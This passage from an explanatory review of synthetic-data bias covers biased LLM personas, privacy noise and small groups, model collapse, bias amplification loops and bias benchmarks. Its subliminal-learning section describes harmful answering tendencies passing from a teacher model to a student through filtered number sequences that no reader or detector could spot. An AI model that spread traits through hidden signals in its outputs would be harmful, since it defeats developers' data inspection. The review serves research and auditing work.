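| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 0.05% | 29.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give different results. Each model's ten populations were very similar, so generating more people from one model would only repeat its patterns. But the models differed so much from each other that a company testing a product on personas from Llama 3.2 3B would have no women in its sample, while one using GPT-3.5 would have hardly any men.

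A personality questionnaire doesn't show anyone's race, so there is no single correct answer to compare these figures with. GPT-4o had also filled in the questionnaires itself, imitating a group of 655 women and 171 men with an average age of about 19. Still, most of the personas lived in large American cities such as Chicago and New York, where it is hard to think of a reference population that is at most 1 per cent Black.

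Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaires to give every person the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30 to 94 per cent in GPT-4o's personas and from 3 to 99 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that supports a link between psychoticism and being LGBTQ+. A student model trained on these personas could learn to associate being gay or non-binary with a disturbed personality, even if no description contained an insult.

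The models followed the instructions about personality but filled in everything else about the personas from their own associations. An ordinary quality check could easily miss this, because when the personas answered the same questionnaire again, their scores were close to the original ones.

### Small groups and private data

Hospitals and statistical offices often generate synthetic records so that they can share data without exposing real people. Many of them want a formal guarantee of privacy, and the standard one is differential privacy. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one more person in it, and A the procedure that generates the synthetic records. For every set S of possible results, the guarantee requires

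P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means strong protection. If ε is 1 and δ is close to 0, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, which makes it hard to tell from the output whether that person was in the dataset. To achieve this, the procedure adds random noise to the statistics it takes from the real data. The same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more than a large group's. An error of 10 people changes a count of 1,000 by 1 per cent, but a count of 100 by 10 per cent.

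Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether this harms small groups in practice. They used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. They had several generators produce 500,000 synthetic records each and compared these with the real records for each group. The error measure is half the sum of the differences between the real and synthetic shares. If 60 per cent of a group really rent their homes and 40 per cent own them, and the synthetic shares are 65 and 35, the error is 5 points. Andrey and colleagues averaged such errors over all pairs of attributes, such as age and occupation. These are the results for AIM, the generator that did best overall:

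| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, strong privacy (ε = 1) | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| One generator, no privacy protection | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| One generator per group, strong privacy | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
| One generator per group, no privacy protection | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

With strong privacy, the error for Black men was three times the error for white men. But the gap was even larger without any privacy protection, so noise can't be the main cause here. (That doesn't mean noise helps, since the version without protection was a variant that Andrey and colleagues built themselves, and it may differ in other ways.)

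The rows with one generator per group help explain the gap. A generator of this type can't represent every relationship between attributes, so it has to select the most important ones. When it learns from everyone together, it tends to select those that matter for the majority. Giving each group its own generator cut the error for Black men from 12.03 to 2.98 without noise. It made little difference with strong privacy, because each generator had to estimate everything from its own group's records, and the noise distorted the estimates more for smaller groups. Privacy protection can therefore add to the harm, but a small group can also be harmed without it because the generator learned mostly from other people.

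Andrey and colleagues also trained classifiers on the synthetic records to predict people's incomes and tested them on real records. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier scores a random high earner above a random low earner. With AIM and strong privacy, this probability was 1.2 percentage points lower for white men and 2.0 lower for Black men than with a classifier trained on real data. Most generators reduced accuracy more for Black people than for white people, but MST, a simpler generator, reduced it by 10.4 points for white women and 8.0 for Black men. An error in the records affects a prediction only if it involves something the classifier uses, so the same synthetic dataset can work reasonably well for a group in one use and badly in another.

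In this study, the ideal generator copies the real data perfectly for every group. Such a copy would also preserve any historical bias in the records.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, someone who examined the synthetic data closely enough could find the bias. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can also pick up a trait from data that never mention it. The final version appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

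In the main experiment, researchers told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned the same original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining sequences and asked this new model (the student) questions such as what its favourite animal was. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, across several animals and trees, students named their teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite.

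The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or solutions to maths problems, and it extended beyond harmless preferences. When the teacher tended to give harmful answers, students trained on its numbers began to give them too, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

To check whether the filter had missed some hint about owls, Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to detect the traits in the data and read many examples themselves, without success. Stronger evidence against a missed hint is that the data usually passed on a trait only when the student closely matched the model that generated them. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. If the numbers had contained a hint that any reader could understand, Qwen2.5 should have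 picked it up too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the need for a match. If the teacher and the student start from the same parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set out the geometry. Suppose that the teacher lies at distance ε from the common starting point, and that the student moves by a distance d, of which a part m is in the teacher's direction. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

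d² − 2εm.

If ε is 1, d is 0.1 and m is 0.05, the change in squared distance is 0.01 − 0.10, or −0.09, and the distance shrinks from 1 to about 0.95. The student was only learning to continue number sequences, but the adjustments that make it better at imitating this teacher overlap with those that gave the teacher its preference for owls. In a model with different starting parameters, the same adjustments would have different effects. The theorem covers only a single small step, and it doesn't predict which traits will pass to the student or how strongly.

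### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of parameters W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (a/r) × B × A,

where B and A are two much thinner tables, a is a scaling factor, and r, the rank, is their width. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

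Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, at many ranks. When a preference passed to the student, the effect was weak at very low ranks, stronger at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ones. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't pass at all. When they trained all the parameters in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared.

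The effect also depended heavily on context. Qwen models normally receive a standing instruction that names the model and its maker. Nief and colleagues included this instruction while fine-tuning a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the test used the same instruction, 50.4 per cent of the answers at rank 32 mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning. The figure was 12.9 per cent without the instruction and 19.9 per cent with one that called the model ChatGPT. A developer who changed the standing instruction before releasing a model could unknowingly remove most of the effect.

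Other researchers have found the effect outside these limits. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher its trait by a stronger method, and the trait passed to the student even when they trained all the parameters. They also cite Feng (2026), who found the effect at every LoRA rank after adjusting the training settings and the amount of data for each.

The word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title is therefore too strong, although their results do show that the effect is fragile when the teacher gets its trait from a simple instruction. They also couldn't examine the setting where Cloud and colleagues found the strongest results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

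Hatami and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in models that handle both pictures and text. They trained teacher models to prefer pictures of a certain animal, or faces with a certain feature such as a beard or headwear. The teachers then counted geometric shapes in unrelated pictures and wrote numbers within a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these numbers chose the animal their teacher was trained to prefer up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. The effect varied in size with the model and the preference.

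Most of these experiments tested simple preferences, which Cloud and colleagues name as a limitation of their own work. A liking for owls is much simpler than a tendency to give women lower salaries, which depends on the job, the applicant and the question. A preference for beards is somewhat closer to such a bias, since it could favour men when a system chooses between photographs, but Hatami and colleagues did not test for that. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that social bias can also pass from one model to another through harmless-looking text.

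Developers can't rule out this kind of inheritance just by reading the data. The Nature paper suggests that safety evaluations may also need to consider where a model and its training data came from.

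## Repeated training on model output

A student model may later become a teacher. Its output trains another model, whose output trains the next, and errors can build up along the chain. This repeated training can cause model collapse, which is the loss of rare cases and of quality. It can also cause bias amplification. The two often occur together, but they have different causes and either can occur alone.

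*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) traces model collapse to two kinds of error. A generator may be too simple to represent its data, and a finite sample of its output can miss unusual cases by chance. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a set of biographies belong to a minority, and a generator that has learned this share exactly writes 100 new biographies. The chance that none describes a member of the minority is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a model trained only on the new biographies can't learn that the group exists.

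Errors of this kind don't favour either group on average. If women make up 30 per cent of the people in one dataset and the generator is accurate, their expected share in the next dataset is still 30 per cent, although the actual share may be 28 or 33. After enough rounds, these random errors leave only one gender, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is women. Bias amplification, by contrast, consistently shifts the share in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

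Wyllie and colleagues trained a chain of image generators on handwritten digits, coloured red or green to represent two groups. The digits eventually merged into a shape like an 8, but the two colours stayed about equally common, so the generators collapsed without erasing a group. Bias can also grow without collapse. A model that only adds labels to real photographs can't damage the pictures, but its labels can become more biased with each round of training.

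### The argument that bias must grow

It is easy to conclude that repeated training on model output must make bias worse. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. A model's output shows more bias than the data it learned from.
2. The next model learns this stronger bias.
3. That model's output becomes training data in turn.
4. Nothing pulls the data back towards their original state.

If all four hold in every round, bias rises to its maximum. However, output doesn't always exaggerate the bias in the data. In the earlier cooking example, a classifier that picks its answers at random in the learned proportions adds no bias. Post-training can also push a model away from the bias in its pretraining data, as it may have done in the hiring tests where models favoured women. Repeated training would then strengthen the newer bias.

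The next model usually learns what its predecessor's output contains, which can make the drift hard to notice. Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of classifiers in which each learned from the previous one's labels. Every classifier looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when measured against its predecessor's labels. With the coloured digits, the equalized odds gap averaged less than 0.06 in each round by this measure, but it grew to more than 0.2 when measured against the original labels.

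Model output returns as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions that researchers at Google began watermarking machine translations because they feared their system would learn from its own translations on the web. But the web contains output from many models, which may not all be biased in the same direction.

People continue to write, take photographs and label things, so the claim that nothing corrects the drift in the data is the easiest to doubt. How much this new human material helps depends on how much of it each round of training includes.

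### How human data limit the drift

Taori and Hashimoto studied a dataset that grows in rounds. Each round adds m human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the latest model, and a new model then trains on everything collected so far. They asked how far a model's bias, such as the share of people it labels as women, can move from the bias in the original human data.

The answer depends on how closely a model reproduces the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if, on average, the bias of the model's output differs from that of its training data by no more than an amount δ. (This is a different property from calibration within groups, which concerns risk scores.) They prove that, if δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger,

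total amplification ≤ [(m + k)/m] × δ,

no matter how many rounds follow. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ.

An invented example shows why the drift can stop. Let s(t) be men's share of the engineers in the training data in round t, and h the share of each round's data that comes from people. The human data always contain the original share, s(0), and each model's output exceeds its training data by a. Then

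s(t+1) = h × s(0) + (1−h) × (s(t) + a).

The share stops changing when s(t+1) equals s(t), which happens at

s(0) + a × (1−h)/h.

Suppose that men are 60 per cent of the engineers at the start and that every model adds 3 percentage points:

| Human share of the data | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 63% |
| 10% | 62.7% | 71.1% | 77.6% | 87% |
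| None | 63.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

The same small exaggeration in each round is almost harmless with 50 per cent human data and serious with 10 per cent. At the limit, the share in the model's output is s(0) + a/h, a further 3 points above the share in its data. This has the same form as Taori and Hashimoto's bound, because h corresponds to m/(m+k). These figures are only an illustration, because a real model's exaggeration changes as the data change and can be zero or negative. If it is zero, the expected share stays at 60 per cent even without human data.

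Keeping old data also helps. Suppose no new human data arrive and each round adds as many machine-labelled examples as there were human examples at the start. If developers keep everything, a more detailed version of the bound limits amplification to about 3δ after ten rounds. If they replace the whole dataset each time and every model adds the full δ, the tenth round's output is 11δ away from the original data.

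Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. In the first test, half of the pictures in a dataset showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When the model labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. The classifiers also became more accurate, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

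These classifiers always gave the most likely answer, so their stability may seem surprising. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with earlier research on classifiers that fit every training example. When such a classifier can't easily tell a group of pictures apart, its answers for them tend to have roughly the same proportions as the labels it was trained on.

A test with imSitu, the collection of activity pictures that Zhao and colleagues had used, gave a different result. Taori and Hashimoto chose activities in which women made up 60 to 80 per cent of the people, with an average of about 70 per cent. The first model, which had learned only from human labels, already answered "woman" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures, and 95 per cent when it labelled half. For activities with more men, the answers drifted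 towards "man".

Here δ was about 20 percentage points, so with half human labels the theorem's upper bound on the share would be 110 per cent, which is no limit at all. Most of the distortion came before any feedback, as the first model added about 20 points and the next 16 rounds added 5 to 7 in total.

For text, the result depended on how GPT-2 chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had it complete sentences from a collection in which 23 per cent of the human completions were toxic. They started with 20,000 human examples and added 5,000 in each round, 80 per cent of them completed by the model. When the model drew words at random from the more likely options, 14.5 per cent of its completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. In another version, it searched for the most probable sentence, and the rate fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent, slightly further below the rate in the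 human data. The search method also raised the number of quotation marks per text from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical bound. Random sampling raised it only from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Image generators that learn from their own pictures

Wyllie and colleagues examined the extreme case in which only machine-made data remain. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attractiveness. Each new image generator learned only from the previous generator's pictures, and each new classifier learned to predict attractiveness from the previous classifier's labels. Accuracy fell by 15 per cent, and one gender disappeared from the generated faces.

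Wyllie and colleagues describe this as the complete erasure of the "minoritized" group, but the group that disappeared was men, who made up 42 per cent of the original pictures. They classified men as the minoritized group partly because the collapsing generators had shifted towards producing pictures of women. The experiment shows that a large group can vanish within a few rounds, but it does not show that the loop disproportionately removes groups that already face discrimination.

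The generators did not always move towards the majority, either. About 51 per cent of the original faces were labelled "attractive", but most of the generated faces ended up outside that category, possibly because the pictures had become so poor. By Wyllie and colleagues' own standard, the output stopped being useful for training classifiers somewhere between the first and fifth rounds. The generators were simple models called variational autoencoders, and better ones might produce useful output for more rounds.

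In the coloured-digit experiment, Wyllie and colleagues also varied the share of machine-made pictures. Accuracy fell more slowly when more of the pictures were real, but it fell even when all of them were real, because the labels still came from the previous classifier. Human data have to replace the part of the data that is drifting, which in this case was the labels.

Even human data can drift if a system changes who contributes. People who get poor results may stop using the system, so the next human sample contains fewer of them. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by choosing real examples in proportion to the previous classifier's decisions. Half of the data was human, which greatly slowed the collapse, but this half had itself become less balanced. In the engineer example, s(0) would no longer be fixed.

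Other research on images is also mixed. Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether generated images would amplify bias in later models, and one literature review cites their study as evidence of both amplification and reduction.

### Political news

Language models have shown a similar drift in political slant. Slant concerns views rather than groups of people, so these results apply to social bias only if the mechanism is similar. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among outlets rated left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. They then had the model write new versions of the articles from short passages of the originals, trained the next model on those versions, and continued this way for ten rounds.

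After GPT-2 was trained on balanced human articles, a separate classifier judged 53.7 per cent of its output to be right-leaning. This share rose to 67.6 per cent in the sixth round and then levelled off. The writing also deteriorated, and by the tenth round one article mostly repeated the words "the president". GPT-2 generated its text deterministically rather than drawing words at random, and Taori and Hashimoto found deterministic generation less stable.

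Two changes maintained quality and reduced the slant. When 10 per cent of the training articles in each round were written by people, 41.9 per cent of the output in the tenth round was right-leaning. When each model also trained on all the data from earlier rounds, the figure was 42.7 per cent. Both are well below the 53.7 per cent at the start, so the loop with some human data ended closer to balance than a single round of training had.

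Wang, Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bias can grow without model collapse. Their main evidence is a second run that began with only centrist articles. With 10 per cent human articles in every round, the text remained readable, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent. However, all the human articles in this run were centrist, so a perfect copy of the original data would have scored 100 per cent. The output became more centrist than the mixture each model learned from, but this brought it closer to the original data. Taori and Hashimoto's test with real photographs is a clearer example of amplification without collapse.

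Wang, Wu and colleagues also looked inside GPT-2 for separate causes of the changes in slant and text quality. Across 66 versions of the model, they compared these changes with changes in 9,216 of its neurons (small computing units). The weights of 3,243 neurons changed along with slant and those of 1,033 along with quality. The two groups had 389 neurons in common, close to the 364 or so expected if the groups were unrelated. This is consistent with separate mechanisms, but a correlation doesn't show that these neurons cause either problem.

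In a later study, *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used newer models and added a comparison with human data. They imitated a company that repeatedly trains its model on the model's own answers to users' requests. If the model serves one group worse, that group sends fewer requests, and the next dataset contains less about it. To simulate this, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles, the disadvantaged side in this experiment, from 40 to 22 per cent over three rounds.

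In one version the same model kept training, and in the other each round began again from the base model. The table shows the share of right-leaning output from Llama3.1-8B, where 0.5 is neutral:

| | Start | After 3 rounds with human articles | After 3 rounds with model-written articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model keeps training | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.714 |
| Each round starts from the base model | 0.559 | 0.609 | 0.649 |

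The mix of left and right changed in both cases, so the comparison with human articles shows that the changing mix can account for only a small part of the rise to 0.714. Starting again from the base model removed most of the difference between human and synthetic data. This suggests that much of the drift built up in the model because it kept what it had learned in earlier rounds.

The simulated loss of users seems to have added little to the drift. In a test with Llama2-7B, the score rose from 0.580 to 0.740 when the disadvantaged side's share shrank, and to 0.746 when the share stayed fixed but each round used new articles as prompts. Adding text from another model didn't stop the drift either, so such text is not a substitute for human text. When half of the synthetic text came from Llama3.1-8B and half from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller model being trained, its score still rose from 0.616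 to 0.718.

The training method also mattered. When Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers, judged only on readability, the score fell slightly, from 0.631 to 0.613. The experiment was preliminary, but it is another case in which the loop didn't increase bias.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also report that gaps in mathematics performance between easy school-exam questions and hard olympiad questions shrank over the rounds, while the models got worse overall. These were not gaps between groups of people. A gap can shrink because a model can no longer solve the easy questions, which benefits nobody.

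### Does bias appear before other damage?

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports evidence that bias can grow before a model shows other signs of collapse. Developers who monitor only general quality could therefore miss it. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five more rounds on biographies it had generated. In the seeded runs, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so a little over half of the average text was synthetic. In the few-shot runs, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

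After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and two possible professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession they calculated the equal opportunity gap, here the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the model identified correctly. They combined the 28 gaps into one score:

gap score = √(average of the squared gaps).

The table compares the score with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In all three runs, each round continued training the model from the previous round. The human-only run, from the study's appendix, used the original biographies in every round.

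| Round | Human-only: gap score | Human-only: MMLU | Seeded: gap score | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap score | Few-shot: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 40.31 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 38.19 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 36.29 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 34.57 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
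| 5 | – | – | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

The seeded run alone doesn't show that bias came first. By the third round, the model had lost 6.6 of the 10 points it would eventually lose on MMLU, while the gap score had risen by only 2.7 of its eventual 6.2 points. The largest increase in the gap score came after most of the loss of general knowledge.

MMLU also fell steadily in the human-only run, to 34.57 after four more rounds, compared with 33.82 in the seeded run. Most of the loss therefore came from training a small model only on biographies, whoever had written them. The gap score stayed at 12.57 with human text but reached 20.37 with synthetic text. In the few-shot run, the gap score had risen to 18.82 by the second round, when MMLU was still no lower than in the human-only run. This gives some support to the claim that synthetic text affected bias before it did much extra damage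 to general knowledge.

The study also cites perplexity as a sign that the model was still working well. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. It fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, which the model had partly written. Perplexity can fall on such data simply because the model's text has become more uniform and therefore easier to predict. It also fell in Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiment while GPT-2's articles were becoming incoherent.

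In the few-shot run, the gap score returned almost to its starting point. By then the MMLU score was close to random guessing, and accuracy in identifying professions had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent. The model may have treated women and men more alike because it was misidentifying the professions of more people in both groups. An auditor who tested only the last version would have found about the same bias as at the start and missed the rise in between.

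The average also hides large swings. In the seeded run, the model became steadily worse at recognising male nurses, and the gap between them and female nurses grew from 9 points at the start to 43 in the fifth round. But in another set of seeded runs, which trained a fresh copy of the model each round, the gap went from 8 points in the third round to 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. The researchers report no repeated runs that would show how much of this is chance. Other tests of bias also gave conflicting results. In the seeded run, one score for gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences in a different test ended slightly lower than it began.

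When each round started from a fresh copy of the model, most of the increase came in the first round. The seeded gap score rose from 13.18 to 17.51 in that round and was 17.92 in the fifth. This looks more like ordinary bias inheritance than compounding bias. As with the news articles, bias grew more when a single model kept training on its own output.

The seeded runs also show that a large share of human text doesn't always provide much protection. Nearly half of each biography was human-written, but it was always the opening, which often establishes whether the person is a woman or a man. The model wrote much of the description of their work. Keeping the human openings preserved the number of women in the data much better than the descriptions of them.

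### How much of the data is still human?

The researchers know the human share in these experiments because they set it, but it is much harder to determine for models trained on the web. The research on fairness collapse cites work by Dolezal and colleagues (2026) on the spread of machine-written text online. However, an estimate for the web as a whole can't simply replace 1 − h in the formula, because developers filter web pages, give some sources more weight than others and add their own synthetic text.

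Up to about two fifths of the training mixture for Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, may be synthetic. If a fifth of the rest were also machine-written, people would have written 48 per cent of the mixture (0.6 × 0.8). But most of the synthetic text rephrases web pages, so some of its content still comes from people. It also doesn't come from a long chain of models that learned only from each other. The experiments with entirely synthetic data are therefore a poor guide to pretraining today.

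Wyllie and colleagues cite evidence that some paid annotators use language models to do their work. A developer who pays for human ratings to correct a model's drift could therefore receive ratings generated by another model.

No single share of human data is known to be safe. Reviewing earlier work, Wang, Wu and colleagues report that small amounts of human data slowed model collapse without preventing it, while Seddik and colleagues (2024) stopped it in a small language model with 50 or 80 per cent human data. Those experiments measured quality, not bias. Taori and Hashimoto's result implies that the share needed to control bias also depends on how much each model exaggerates it. When half the labels came from humans, the dog classifier barely changed, while the imSitu model still predicted "woman" 95 per cent of the time.

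The risk is probably greatest for a company that repeatedly fine-tunes one model on that model's own answers. The share of human data in its training set can be close to zero, and the company may not be able to raise it later. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that a licence for the original data can expire, and that users can ask a company to delete their data.

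## Tests for bias in datasets, models and synthetic data

A company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the model's own answers will notice growing bias only if it tests for it, and the result can depend on the test. In the seeded runs of the fairness-collapse experiment, one score for gender stereotypes doubled while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell slightly. Both results can be correct because the tests control for different factors and leave out different things.

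### Counting people, roles and labels

The most basic test of a dataset compares its make-up with a reference population. If women are 10 per cent of the engineers in a collection of photographs but 20 per cent of working engineers, their share of the collection is half their share of the workforce. This comparison doesn't measure how the photographs portray women, for example whether they show them only taking notes while a man explains a diagram.

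A co-occurrence test measures how often a group appears together with a role or a word. A simple version is

association = (group's share of the examples with the word) / (group's share of all examples).

In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern people were about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the whole collection, a ratio of about 3. A ratio of 1 means no association, but the group may still be underrepresented. For example, the ratio is 1 if women are 5 per cent of the people in a collection and 5 per cent of its doctors. The test also ignores meaning, so it counts "she never wanted to be a nurse" as a link between women and nursing.

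To check labels, an auditor needs a second measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with equal scores from the hospital algorithm and counted their chronic conditions. Where no second measure exists, an auditor can test the labellers, for example by giving them the same message in standard American English and in African American English and comparing how often they mark each version as offensive. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not which rate is closer to the truth.

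### When nobody recorded the group

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, but many datasets don't record this. Auditors then often infer it from names, addresses or photographs, and their mistakes can make the test overstate or understate the difference between groups.

Suppose the imaginary lender, which approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, gets 1,000 applications from each group but doesn't record race. An auditor guesses it from names and is wrong about 20 per cent of the people in each group. Those marked as white then include 800 white applicants, 480 of them approved, and 200 Black applicants, 90 of them approved. Their approval rate is 57 per cent, and the rate for those marked as Black is 48 per cent, so a gap of 15 points looks like one of 9. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions,

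measured gap = true gap × (w + b − 1),

where w is the share of those marked as white who really are white, and b the same share for those marked as Black. Here that gives 15 × 0.6.

In practice, mistakes in guessing race may well be related to the approval decisions. Suppose half of the Black applicants live in mainly Black neighbourhoods and have an approval rate of 35 per cent, while the rest live elsewhere and have a rate of 55 per cent. If the auditor guesses race from addresses and marks everyone outside those neighbourhoods as white, the measured rates are 35 per cent for Black applicants and 58 per cent for white applicants, a gap of 23 points.

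An auditor therefore can't assume that guessed labels always understate a gap. A better approach is to ask a sample of applicants for their race and compare the error rates of the guesses among approved and refused people. Like the labels for LAION-400M, a guess from a photograph still describes appearance rather than identity. Appearance may be the right thing to measure if the suspected cause of the gap is a landlord's first impression.

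### Associations between words

Some tests of models examine the numbers that represent words inside them. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the best-known one in 2017, adapting a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. It uses two sets of words to compare, such as technical and caring occupations, and two sets of reference words, such as words for men and words for women. For each occupation w, it calculates

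s(w) = (average similarity of w to the men's words) − (average similarity of w to the women's words).

The final score is

[(average s for technical occupations) − (average s for caring occupations)] / (standard deviation of s over all the occupations).

Suppose s is 0.10 for "engineer", 0.06 for "mechanic", −0.08 for "carer" and −0.12 for "nurse". The averages are 0.08 and −0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.092, and the score is 0.18/0.092, or 1.95. The highest possible score with sets of equal size is 2. But if all four values were ten times smaller, the score would still be 1.95, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A high score therefore shows that an association is consistent across the words, but the association may still be weak.

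Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender associations of occupation words with the share of women in those occupations in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. The test detects a real pattern, in this case largely historical bias, but it can't show whether a system that uses these representations will treat anyone differently. It's also harder to apply to current language models, in which a word's representation changes with the sentence around it, so the tester has to choose sentences as well as words.

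### Sentence pairs

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues published in 2020, tests which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Paid online workers wrote its 1,508 pairs, which cover nine kinds of bias. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. A pair in this style might be "Women can't read maps" and "Men can't read maps".

For each version, the test calculates how probable the shared words ("can't read maps") are, given the word for the group. It leaves out the probability of the group word itself so that a model doesn't appear biased merely because "men" is more common in its training data. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the shared words are more probable in the more stereotyped sentence. A model with no preference would score 50, and BERT, a widely used model at the time, scored 60.5.

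The score is the same whether a model assigns the stereotype a probability 1 per cent higher or a hundred times higher. Strong biases in opposite directions can also average out to 50. Results for particular groups are imprecise. For example, only 60 of the pairs concern disability, so a score of 50 on them has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

### Questions with an "unknown" answer

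BBQ, a set of questions that Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model uses a stereotype to fill in missing information. An item in its format could read: "A 72-year-old and a 25-year-old were in a phone shop. Who was struggling with the new phone?" The model can choose the older person, the younger person or "unknown", which is correct in this ambiguous version. A clear version adds a sentence that gives the answer, and that answer contradicts the stereotype as often as it confirms it. BBQ also reverses the question, here by asking who found the phone easy to use, so that a model can't do well by always naming the same person.

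For the clear versions, the bias score is

2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1.

The bias score runs from −1, when every answer other than "unknown" contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every such answer fits it. For the ambiguous versions of the questions, the test multiplies the same kind of score by the share of wrong answers, because a model that correctly answers "unknown" hasn't applied a stereotype.

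Suppose a developer gives a model 100 variants of the ambiguous item and asks each time who was struggling. The model answers "unknown" 60 times, names the older person 30 times and names the younger person 10 times. Of the 40 answers that name someone, 30 fit the stereotype, so the unadjusted score is 2 × 30/40 − 1, or 0.5. Multiplying by the error rate of 40/100 gives an adjusted score of 0.2.

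In 100 clear variants, the older person is the right answer in 50 and the younger person in the other 50. The model answers 48 of the first group and 40 of the second correctly, and names the wrong person in the rest. It therefore names the older person 58 times, 48 correctly and 10 incorrectly, for a score of 2 × 0.58 − 1, or 0.16. A model that made no mistakes would score 0.

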